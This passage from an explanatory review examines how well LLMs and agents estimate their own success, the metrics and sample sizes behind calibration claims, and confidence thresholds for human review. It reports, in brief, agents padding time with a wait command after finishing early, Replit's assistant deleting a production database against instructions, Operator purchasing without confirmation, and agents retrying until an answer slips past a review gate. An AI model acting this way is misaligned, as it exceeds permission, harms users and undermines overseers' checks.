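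The table gives the average predicted success rates. The "before" and bug-search figures are the sum of the actual success rate and the reported overconfidence.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
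| Three quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Someone who knows a model's overall success rate would get better Brier scores by predicting that rate for every task than by using these estimates. The scores would be about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude (lower is better). The best scores that Kaddour and colleagues report for any method are 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively.

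Claude's estimates during the work show how an average can mislead. Their average fell from 58% to 17%, so at some point after the halfway mark it must have been close to the true success rate of 27%. A tester who asked only then would have found almost no overall overconfidence. But the growing doubt didn't help identify the failures, because Claude's confidence fell slightly further on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

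Seeing the finished work didn't clearly help either. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for predictions made before the work than after it (0.64 against 0.55 for Claude, for example), though none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one task where the code failed, an agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success because it expected the right name for a browser setting to be hard to find, while an agent that saw the finished code gave 82%.

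On single questions, by contrast, Kale (2026) found in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally judged their own success more accurately after answering than before. On mathematics problems, their average ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Working through a problem may reveal how hard it is, whereas a reviewer who can't run the tests on a software fix has to judge it largely by reading it.

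Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models but more than doubled the cost per task. For GPT, it lowered confidence by almost the same amount on good and bad fixes, so ordinary recalibration would have reduced its overconfidence better. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell further on the bad fixes, which suggests that the reviewer found real problems, but 100 tasks were too few to confirm the difference.

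### Results on other kinds of task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, all at Princeton, tested 15 commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which calls for web browsing and file handling, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The agents rated their confidence after finishing. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

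As with *Humanity's Last Exam*, better calibration could simply mean that newer models succeed more often while stating the same confidence. The GAIA results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that errors in a benchmark can make agents look overconfident. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in the other 24, such as wrong reference answers. Leaving those out improved the agents' measured calibration, because the benchmark no longer marked correct solutions wrong when agents were confident in them. Software tests that reject a valid fix would distort the coding results in the same way, but only a very large number of such tests could explain Gemini's 55-point gap after the work.

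Studies of open-weight models find overconfidence too. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three of these models to predict their chance of success on command-line tasks from two benchmarks before starting. Each model then attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its real chance of success than a single attempt. The large model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on the other. The other two models, with about 9 billion parameters each, were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and one of the smaller models both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of its 32 attempts, while the smaller model failed every time.

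*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents working on long search tasks were 77% confident on average halfway through, but only 31% of their attempts succeeded. The expected calibration error of 0.46 is almost exactly the difference between those figures, so the agents were overconfident at nearly every confidence level. Early confidence was also a weak predictor of which attempts would fail. It was still weak when one open model was asked for its confidence in three different ways, so the wording probably isn't the cause.

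### Estimates of time and cost

An agent may be able to complete a task but run out of time or money first. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, six of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to estimate how many tokens they would need for each of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models could inspect the code before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual token use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate.

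Part of this error is unavoidable. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same task four times, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, so no single estimate could have been right for all four runs. An agent could express this uncertainty by giving a range and the probability that actual use will fall within it. A tester could then compare that probability with how often it does. The researchers asked only for single figures, so their results show that the estimates were inaccurate but don't measure calibration. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also used more than twice as many tokens to make the prediction as to do the task.

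Agents tend to be too pessimistic about how long tasks will take them. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models' estimates before agentic tasks were 5 to 10 times too high. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) also found that forecasts were mostly too high in tests of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Models may have learned how long work takes from text about people, who are usually slower, but neither paper establishes the cause.

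*AgentTime* also tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time, from about a minute to 60 hours, on 222 tasks. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long. But in 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task early and then ran a command to wait until the time was up.

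### Rare actions

An agent can have a low average calibration error and still, very occasionally, do something disastrous. On this problem, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Serrano and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier models can take actions at very low rates. How often a model takes an action differs from its stated confidence that the action is right, so an agent might take a rare action and still describe it as almost certainly correct.

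Language models usually choose their output by random sampling, so even an action with a tiny probability will occur if the model makes enough decisions. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the wrong files at each step. In a test of 100 tasks with 100 steps each, it has a 37% chance of never doing so. A company that runs 100,000 such tasks should expect about 1,000 deletions.

Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores how much harm a failure does, so it would miss the danger of a deletion even if the test included one. Suppose an agent states 99% confidence in each of 10,000 tasks and completes 9,900 of them. Its ECE is zero whether the 100 failures are all spelling mistakes or one of them wipes a customer database. The Brier score and AUROC don't account for severity either.

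Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. They separately report how often agents break rules and how severe the violations are. In one incident they mention, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Finding such behaviour before release requires testing for particular harmful actions, with enough attempts to catch rare ones.

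### Long tasks, finished products and permission

Companies increasingly use agents for work that takes hours or days, but the best evidence on whether agents can predict their own success comes from much shorter tasks. Attempts in the study by Kaddour and colleagues lasted up to roughly 15 minutes, and Barkan and colleagues allowed 70 tool calls. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested agents for many hours and measured their control and estimates of time, but did not ask them how likely they were to succeed.

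*AgentTime* also comes closest to testing finished products, because it ran the models inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The tests of predicted success instead used research software to connect the models to their tools. A product's own instructions, memory and tools could make its confidence more or less accurate. None of these tests of predicted success includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and none covers a consumer assistant such as the ChatGPT app as its users see it, though other published tests may.

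An agent can correctly predict that an action will succeed even when it doesn't have permission to take it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. The agent could have accurately predicted whether the purchase would go through.

The nearest evidence comes from *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), which measured how often models inspected safety evidence before acting. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 96% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. When the evidence meant the model should stop, both Claude models always responded correctly, GPT-5.5 did so in 94% of cases and o3 in 88%. These figures describe behaviour and don't measure whether a model knows how likely it is to have permission. To measure that, a tester would have to ask the model for the probability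 that the user has authorised each action and compare its answers with what the user had allowed. None of the studies described here did this, but other studies may have.

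## How prompts, metrics and sample sizes change the result

The studies described so far used different prompts, metrics and numbers of questions, so some of the differences between their figures come from the tests rather than the models. Most of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from open models, because researchers can change one choice at a time and read every probability.

### The same answers in another context

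Researchers often compare a model's stated confidence with its token probabilities to see which is better calibrated. Kim and Kang tested how stable the outcome of such a comparison is. In the first version of their paper, published in May 2026 as *Asking Is Not Enough*, they kept the request for stated confidence fixed and measured the gap between the two signals:

$$g = \text{ECE}_{\text{stated}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{token}}$$

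A negative $g$ means that stated confidence is better calibrated. The study covered three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each as a raw model and as an assistant, on four question sets. The table shows how far $g$ moved on average, in either direction, when one thing changed.

| What changes | Average change in $g$ |
|---|---|
| Raw model or assistant | 0.41 |
| Model family | 0.37 |
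| Text before the answer when reading token probability | 0.28 |
| Question set | 0.17 |
| Probability of the whole answer or of its first token | 0.11 |
| Method of estimating calibration error | 0.01 |

The text before the answer affected the result more than the question set did. One version gave the model only the question, and the other gave it the full prompt asking for a short guess and a probability. For the assistants, this choice alone reversed which signal looked better calibrated in 9 of 12 combinations of model and question set. Using the probability of the reference answer instead of the model's own answer had the same effect. The method of estimating calibration error, which researchers have argued about for years, made little difference here.

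In the revised paper, which tests newer models, changing the context moved $g$ by 0.287 on average across 20 combinations, almost as much as the average size of the gap itself (0.304). The answers, and therefore their accuracy, were the same in both contexts, but their average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the full prompt. This is probably because a model that sees only a question could reply in many ways, including a full sentence, so any particular two-word answer is unlikely. With the full prompt, which includes an instruction to give a short guess, those two words are a more likely reply.

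The context also affected discrimination. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the full prompt, while stated confidence stayed at 0.70. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same answers that either signal is better at finding errors, depending on the context used. Results were more stable on multiple-choice questions because a letter is the only sensible reply. Changing the context for those questions moved $g$ by only about 0.03 for four of the five models, but had a large effect on the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B.

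Recalibration doesn't carry over between contexts either. When Kim and Kang fitted a flexible correction to token probabilities in one context and applied it in the other, the Brier score was 0.12 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted in that same context. A company that recalibrates token probabilities and later rewrites its prompt will probably need new labelled examples.

Stated confidence can change with the wording of the answer. Kim and Kang inserted answers into the prompt and asked the models how likely each was to be right. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, correct answers got 15 points more confidence under the benchmark's preferred name than under an accepted alternative. Across all four question sets, a correct answer got only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. When the correct answers on TriviaQA used the alternative names, the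 wrong answers got slightly more confidence.

The grading rule also affects measured calibration. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered the average accuracy of the same answers from 49% to 39% on three of the question sets. This made stated confidence look more overconfident. It also brought accuracy closer to the token probability after the bare question, which had been far below it on average.

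All of these models are open and most are small, though the context effect was at least as large in Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters. Testers can't repeat the token-probability experiments on most of the newest commercial models, but they can still check whether a model's stated confidence stays the same when the wording changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes judging confidence methods on their robustness, stability and sensitivity to such changes, as well as on calibration.

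### Comparing models of unequal accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that when models are compared, higher accuracy is often mistaken for better judgment about confidence. For example, if two models both state 90% confidence in every answer, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, even though they express confidence in the same way. In the paper's data, the larger a model's lead in accuracy over another, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67 across 40 comparisons).

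They propose three ways to control for accuracy. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another keeps all the questions but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. If the two accuracies are $a_A$ and $a_B$, the weights are

$$w_{\text{right}} = \frac{a_B}{a_A}, \qquad w_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1-a_B}{1-a_A}$$

Counting each right answer as 0.75 of an answer and each wrong one as 2 lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%. The remaining method pools the answers from both models and has each model rate all of them.

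Yang and colleagues applied these methods to open models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families. The table shows stated confidence for two Llama models on FreshQA, a set of factual questions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32.1% | 49.3% |
| ECE, no adjustment | 0.507 | 0.329 |
| ECE, questions with the same outcome | 0.466 | 0.505 |
| ECE, reweighted | 0.472 | 0.519 |
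| ECE, shared pool of answers | 0.442 | 0.316 |

The larger model has a clear lead before adjustment but loses it under two of the three methods. By the published formula, reweighting should leave the weaker model at 0.507, so the reversal may be closer to one point than five. Reweighting can also remove the advantage of reasoning. On the same questions, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.464 with reasoning and 0.607 without it before reweighting, and 0.655 and 0.610 after.

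At least one of the three methods reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of 120 comparisons. That is a lenient count, because each comparison had three chances to reverse and some of the differences were tiny. Only 31 reversals remained when Yang and colleagues required both the original and the adjusted difference to be statistically clear. Reversals were also much less common when the models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other, so as a rule of thumb, a leaderboard's ECE ranking is more reliable for models that close in accuracy.

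#### What the adjustment does to a calibrated model

Two of the methods can make a perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated. For example, a model might give 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 answers at 50% confidence, of which 25 are right. Its accuracy is 70% and its ECE is zero. Matching it to a model with 40% accuracy means counting each right answer as 0.57 and each wrong one as 2. The weighted accuracy is then 72% for the answers given at 90% confidence and 22% for those given at 50%, and the ECE rises to 0.24.

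Yang and colleagues state that the reweighting assumes a model's confidence in its right answers, and in its wrong ones, would be distributed the same way at a different accuracy. A calibrated model breaks this assumption because it would become less confident if the questions got harder, including about the answers it got wrong. Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong has a similar effect, because most of the discarded questions are ones that only the stronger model got right. Having models rate a shared pool of answers avoids the problem, but it measures how well a model judges a set of answers including some it didn't give.

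The unadjusted figure is therefore still the right one for a user who wants to know whether to believe a model when it writes "90%", because a model that is right more often at that confidence deserves more trust, whatever the reason. The adjusted figures are more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether larger models or reasoning models have become better at recognising their own errors, though the example shows that they may have improved even when the adjustment reverses the result.

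### Why the lowest Brier score can mislead

The Brier score has the same problem with accuracy, and the three-part split from the first section shows why. The score is the squared calibration error, minus resolution, plus the base-rate part (the uncertainty term), which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Meteorologists developed this split for forecasters who all face the same weather. If it rains on 30% of days, the base-rate part is 0.21 for everyone, so a lower Brier score has to come from better calibration or better resolution. In question answering, the event is that the model's own answer is right, so each model has its own base rate and can lower its Brier score just by answering more questions correctly.

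In an invented example, a confident model states 100% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. A careful model states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 30% in the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half, so its overall accuracy is 60%.

| | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident model | 0.010 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
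| Careful model | 0 | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.150 |

The confident model has the better Brier score, although it is overconfident and its confidence levels don't help identify wrong answers. It is the better choice for someone who has to accept every answer. For someone who can check half of the answers and correct the errors, the two models are about equally good, because each leaves about five errors per hundred answers. Checking the half that the careful model rates at 30% confidence catches 35 of its 40 errors, while checking any half of the confident model's answers catches about 5 of its 10.

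The tie between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on ConfidenceBench is a real but milder example. Gemini was more accurate, so the base-rate part of its score was lower than Claude's.

When a tester compares two confidence signals for the same answers from one model, the base-rate part of the Brier score is the same for both. The signal with the lower score may still be less calibrated if its resolution is high enough to compensate. Publishing the score's three parts alongside the total would show which signal is better calibrated.

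### A low ECE from flat confidence

ECE can also make uninformative confidence look good. A small benchmark described on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, ranked GPT-4o as the best-calibrated model by ECE. Its author attributes this to the fact that GPT-4o's confidence and accuracy both barely changed and happened to match.

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on ECE alone for this reason. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 3.3, Mistral's Magistral, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. The study included no closed commercial models. The questions came from science and mathematics, and responses on the hardest set averaged about 2,400 tokens.

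One experiment extended the GPT-4 report's comparison of models before and after post-training. Most assistants, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on a single answer letter, whatever the question. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out and were at least as well calibrated as the raw models. The researchers suspect that differences in training are the cause, but they had no access to the details.

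Their other experiment compared stated confidence, P(True), a score built from token probabilities, and answer agreement among 10 samples. They found that only answer agreement was well calibrated. The assistants' stated confidence clustered on a few high values and showed no relationship with accuracy, though the gpt-oss models did somewhat better on hard questions.

One of the paper's summary measures, the correlation between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, can be misleading. A model that is right half as often as its confidence implies, at every level, would be badly overconfident but have a perfect correlation of 1. The measure also gives a bin with five answers the same weight as one with five thousand. Müller and colleagues publish calibration plots and ECE as well, so their finding doesn't depend on the correlation.

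Their conclusion may not apply to factual questions or commercial models. Wang and colleagues found large errors for answer agreement on factual questions. For Claude Opus 4.6, agreement was worse than stated confidence on two of three benchmarks. Answer agreement may work better for long calculations, because an uncertain model's errors can differ each time, whereas a model that has learned a false fact tends to repeat it.

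Clustered confidence values also leave a user with fewer useful thresholds to choose from. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* gives an example in which a user keeps only the predictions above a confidence threshold. Reaching 97.9% accuracy meant rejecting 23.6% of the predictions, and reaching 98% meant rejecting 39.7%, because no confidence values lay between the two thresholds. A graph that joins the two points with a straight line shows options that don't exist and makes the method look better than it is.

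### How many cases a test needs

Even with a good metric, a test may be too small to support its conclusion. Suppose a tester checks $n$ answers, finds no errors, and wants to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors would be $0.99^n$, so the tester needs

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

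Showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 1% takes 299 cases with no errors, usually rounded to 300. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the model makes one error, the 1% claim requires 473 cases. Even a good model will often fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error.

A claim about answers at a given confidence level has to be tested on answers at that level. To show that answers at 99% confidence or higher are wrong less than 1% of the time, a company needs 299 such answers without an error. If one answer in five has confidence that high, the whole test needs about 1,500 questions. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble those in actual use, and that the answer key is correct. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, the claim would be almost impossible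 to establish.

#### The error in a 200-question test

Several of the tests in this field have about 200 questions, including ConfidenceBench and two of the five sets that Yang and colleagues used. For a model with a true accuracy of 76%, the standard error of the measured accuracy on 200 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{200}} \approx 0.030$$

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 6 percentage points either way. Cutting it to 1 point would take about 7,000 questions.

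Accuracy within a bin is less certain than accuracy over the whole sample because each bin holds fewer answers. If 200 answers are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has 20. In a bin where the model is right 80% of the time, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 9 points, so it could easily come out at 65% or 95%.

These random errors raise ECE because it takes the absolute size of each gap, so a bin that looks too confident by chance can't cancel one that looks too cautious. With 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.07. If its answers fell into two bins, at 90% and 60%, the average would be about 0.03. The lowest ECE of any model on ConfidenceBench was 0.067, so part of that may be noise. ConfidenceBench asked each question three times, which evens out random variation in a model's answers but doesn't make up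 for having only 200 questions.

The Brier score doesn't have this upward bias, but it still varies from sample to sample. For a model like the one in the first section's worked example, with half its answers at 90% and half at 60%, the 95% margin of error on 200 questions is about ±0.03. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 over another model is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model is better. Comparing the models question by question can narrow the margin if they tend to do badly on the same questions. Yang and colleagues did this by drawing thousands of random samples of the questions and comparing both models on each sample.

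### The Verification Tax

*The Verification Tax* (2026), a single-author preprint from April, argues that calibration gets harder to verify as models improve. Its main result is a limit on how precisely any method can estimate calibration error from randomly chosen test cases:

$$\text{smallest guaranteed error} \sim \left(\frac{L\,\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $m$ is the number of labelled cases and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong. $L$, called the Lipschitz constant, limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. With $L = 1.4$, for example, the gap at 90% confidence can differ from the gap at 80% by at most 14 points. The formula is a minimax rate, meaning it describes the best result any method can guarantee for the least favourable model. The sign $\sim$ means the formula leaves out a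 constant factor.

A rough calculation shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose a tester uses bins of width $h$ and the confidences are spread evenly. Each bin then holds about $mh$ answers, and when errors are rare, its measured accuracy has a random error of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/(mh)}$. Wider bins reduce this error, but they also blur together confidence levels whose gaps may differ by up to $Lh$. The best width makes the two errors equal:

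$$Lh = \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{mh}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{mL^2}\right)^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Lh = \left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

The error of a calibration estimate shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for an accuracy estimate.

The formula seems at first to contradict the claim that better models are harder to audit, since the limit gets smaller as $\varepsilon$ falls. But it falls more slowly than the error rate does. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the relative precision:

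$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3} = \left(\frac{L}{m\,\varepsilon^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

This grows as errors become rare. The table uses 10,000 labelled cases, $L = 1$ and a constant factor of 1.

| Error rate | Limit on precision | Limit as a multiple of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 points | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1.0 point | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 points | 5 |

For the model that is wrong once in a thousand answers, the test's uncertainty is about five times as large as the error rate, so a test of this size can't show whether the model's remaining doubt is justified. To reduce the uncertainty to the error rate $\varepsilon$, a tester needs about $L/\varepsilon^2$ cases. With $L = 1$, that is 10,000 cases for an error rate of 1% and a million for 0.1%.

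For MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the preprint uses an error rate of about 16% and an estimated $L$ of about 1.4. It gives a limit of about 0.028 for calibration and 0.006 for accuracy, and concludes that calibration is about 4.7 times harder to verify. Recalculating from the rounded inputs gives a calibration limit of 0.025. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the accuracy limit matches an ordinary 95% margin of error, while the calibration limit comes from a formula with an unspecified constant.

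If the tester can choose which inputs to label instead of taking a random sample, the limit improves to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$ and no longer depends on $L$. With 10,000 cases and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.1 points instead of 1 point. Some tests have no correct answers to compare against, such as having another model judge the answers or checking whether a model agrees with itself. Whenever $L$ is at least 1, any such method can be wrong about the calibration error by half of the full scale or more in the worst case. Model judges aren't necessarily that bad in general, but nobody can guarantee a calibration figure without some labelled cases.

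The preprint also covers systems with several components in a row. The number of labelled cases needed to reach a precision of $\delta$ with $K$ components grows at least in proportion to $L^K\varepsilon/\delta^3$. Each added component doubles this minimum if $L$ is 2, but doesn't increase it if $L$ is 1 or less.

All these limits depend on $L$, which testers have to estimate from limited data. They also describe the worst case among models whose confidence can take any value. Many commercial models give only a handful of round numbers, so a tester can measure the accuracy at each number separately, without the blurring that produces the cube root. But if a model gives 99% and is almost always right, its errors are so rare that the tester still needs hundreds of labelled answers at 99% to find out whether the right figure was 99.9% or 97%.

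### What a report must state

Readers can compare two calibration figures only if they can tell that the tests measured the same thing. Kim and Kang propose a checklist for comparisons that involve token probability. It covers whether the model wrote the answer it rated, which answer's token probability the researchers used, how they combined the tokens' probabilities, and what text came before. A report on a commercial model needs these details where they apply, along with several others.

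| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | Dated version, reasoning setting, sampling temperature and any tools |
| Questions | Source, number, and how the testers selected them |
| Confidence | The signal, the exact prompt and scale, and the number of samples for answer agreement |
| Token probability | The answer scored, whole answer or first token, and the text before it |
| Grading | Who or what graded, the matching rule, and how refusals and missing confidence figures counted |
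| Results | Accuracy, average confidence, ECE with its bins, AUROC, and the Brier score with its three parts |
| Precision | Number of answers in each bin, and confidence intervals based on the number of separate questions |

Kim and Kang examined 15 comparisons between stated confidence and other signals in 12 studies. Only 11 of the 15 comparisons fully stated the context for the second signal, and only 7 came with code. Kim and Kang chose the studies through a targeted search and a single person rated them, so the counts don't show how common these omissions are across the field.

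Developers and researchers could avoid many of these problems by releasing one row per question, with the model's answer, its confidence and the grade. Anyone could then recompute the ECE with different bins, split the Brier score into its components, or compare two models on the questions they share. The rows would take up little space, and testers with a private question set could publish only the confidence and the grade.

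## Using a model's confidence to decide when a person must review

A confidence gate lets a system act alone when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the case to a person when it is below. Where to put the threshold depends on what a review costs and what an error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the system's answer is right, $C_r$ the cost of a review and $C_e$ the cost of an error. Acting alone then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_e$, while a review that catches every error costs $C_r$. Acting alone is cheaper only if

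$$p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If an error costs as much as 100 reviews, a review is worth its cost when the chance that the answer is right is below 99%. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 99% confidence, but only 930 are right. Acting on all of them without review produces 70 errors, which cost as much as 7,000 reviews, or seven times the cost of reviewing every answer.

*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* describes a 2026 prototype for insurance claims with a default confidence threshold of 0.7. If the prototype's scores are true probabilities, the formula implies that this threshold suits a company for which an error costs about 3.3 times as much as a review. A company for which errors cost far more would need a higher threshold.

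### Slow and fallible reviewers

The formula assumes that a reviewer is always available and never wrong. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) drops the first assumption. It replaces the cost of one review with the marginal cost of adding a case to the queue, including the extra waiting it causes. If that waiting costs as much as two more reviews, the marginal cost in the example rises from 1 to 3 and the threshold falls from 99% to 97%. When the queue is full, the system has to act without review, however low its confidence.

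Their model keeps the assumption that experts are always right. To drop that too, let $a$ be the chance that a case ends up right after review. A review then has an expected cost of $C_r + (1-a)\,C_e$, and acting alone is cheaper if

$$p > a - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If reviewers get 90% of cases right, the threshold in the example is only 89%. Answers that are right 93% of the time are then better used without review, because acting on one costs 7 on average, while reviewing it costs 11 (1 for the review and 10 for the errors that remain). An operator can't set a sensible threshold without knowing how accurate the reviewers are on the cases in question.

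Errors also differ in how much harm they do and whether a reviewer could fix them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the choice of which answers to check first should depend on both of these factors, as well as the chance of an error and the cost of checking. On its benchmark, when reviewers could check 20% of the answers, ranking by all four factors nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure. It did better on another measure, but that result relies on the benchmark's own assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

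### Why a published average can't set the threshold

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that a model's 99% confidence answers are right 99% of the time. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to a tenth of its answers, but only 93% of those are right, and its confidence matches its accuracy everywhere else. Its ECE is 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006, slightly lower than the 0.007 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 before post-training. If a review costs 1% as much as an error, letting those answers through would still cost seven times as much as reviewing them.

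A published calibration figure may come from different tasks, another version of the model or a different prompt. Even small differences in accuracy matter at high thresholds. If the threshold is 99% because acting on an answer and reviewing it cost the same at that accuracy, then acting on answers that are right 98% of the time costs twice as much, on average, as reviewing them. To check accuracy at that level, an operator needs hundreds of labelled answers from the task where the threshold will be used, all with confidence of 99% or more.

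Some thresholds don't work with particular models. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), which compared models with people at labelling text by theme, found that GPT-4o never gave a confidence above 0.9, so a threshold above that level would send all its labels to a person. Claude Opus used more of the scale, and its agreement with people was 54 percentage points higher on its high-confidence labels than on its low-confidence ones.

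Benchmark averages also come from questions that nobody wrote to avoid human review. Once a model's confidence determines which refunds or code changes can skip review, people have a reason to look for inputs that produce confident errors. Sycophancy could help them, since a model may become more confident in a false claim when the user states it firmly.

An agent could do the same without any intent to deceive, simply by retrying until something passes. If a wrong answer has a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold and the attempts are independent, at least one of 20 wrong attempts will pass 64% of the time:

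$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

An operator can limit retries, but a person who has learned which wording avoids review needs only one attempt. None of the studies cited here measured how easily people or agents can raise a commercial model's confidence by rewording a request.

### Recalibrating on local cases

A defender of confidence gates can accept these objections and still argue that an operator doesn't need the published figure, as long as the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The operator can use labelled cases from the actual task to measure how often answers at each confidence level are right, and set the review threshold from that.

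*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares ways of scoring answers from one small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Over 98% of the test questions came from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a given passage. The model's stated confidence had a low expected calibration error (ECE 0.07) but separated correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance (AUROC 0.57). A small classifier that read the model's internal activity separated them better (AUROC 0.88) but was less well calibrated (ECE 0.22).

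When Alves and Vermeersch set each threshold so that at least 95% of the answers acted on were right, the classifier let through 62.1% of all answers and stated confidence let through none, even though stated confidence had the lower ECE. Platt scaling then cut the classifier's ECE to 0.006 without changing how it ranked the answers. No such correction could have improved how stated confidence ranked them.

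#### Temperature scaling, step by step

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for their image classifiers, is even simpler than Platt scaling. The operator collects cases with known answers, along with the model's confidence in each. The next step is to convert each confidence into log-odds, divide by a number $T$ (the temperature), and convert the result back into a probability:

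$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}}$$

The operator then chooses the $T$ that makes the known outcomes most likely under the corrected probabilities. This is Platt scaling with $a = 0$ and $b = 1/T$. When the model gives probabilities for several options, the operator divides the logit of each option by $T$ instead.

In the running example, a temperature of about 1.78 turns 99% into 93%, 95% into 84% and 90% into 78%. To reach 99% after the correction, the model would have to state about 99.97%, which a model that writes whole percentages can't do. An answer at 100% stays at 100% at any temperature because its log-odds are infinite, so the operator has to lower it to an arbitrary figure, such as 99.9%, before applying the correction.

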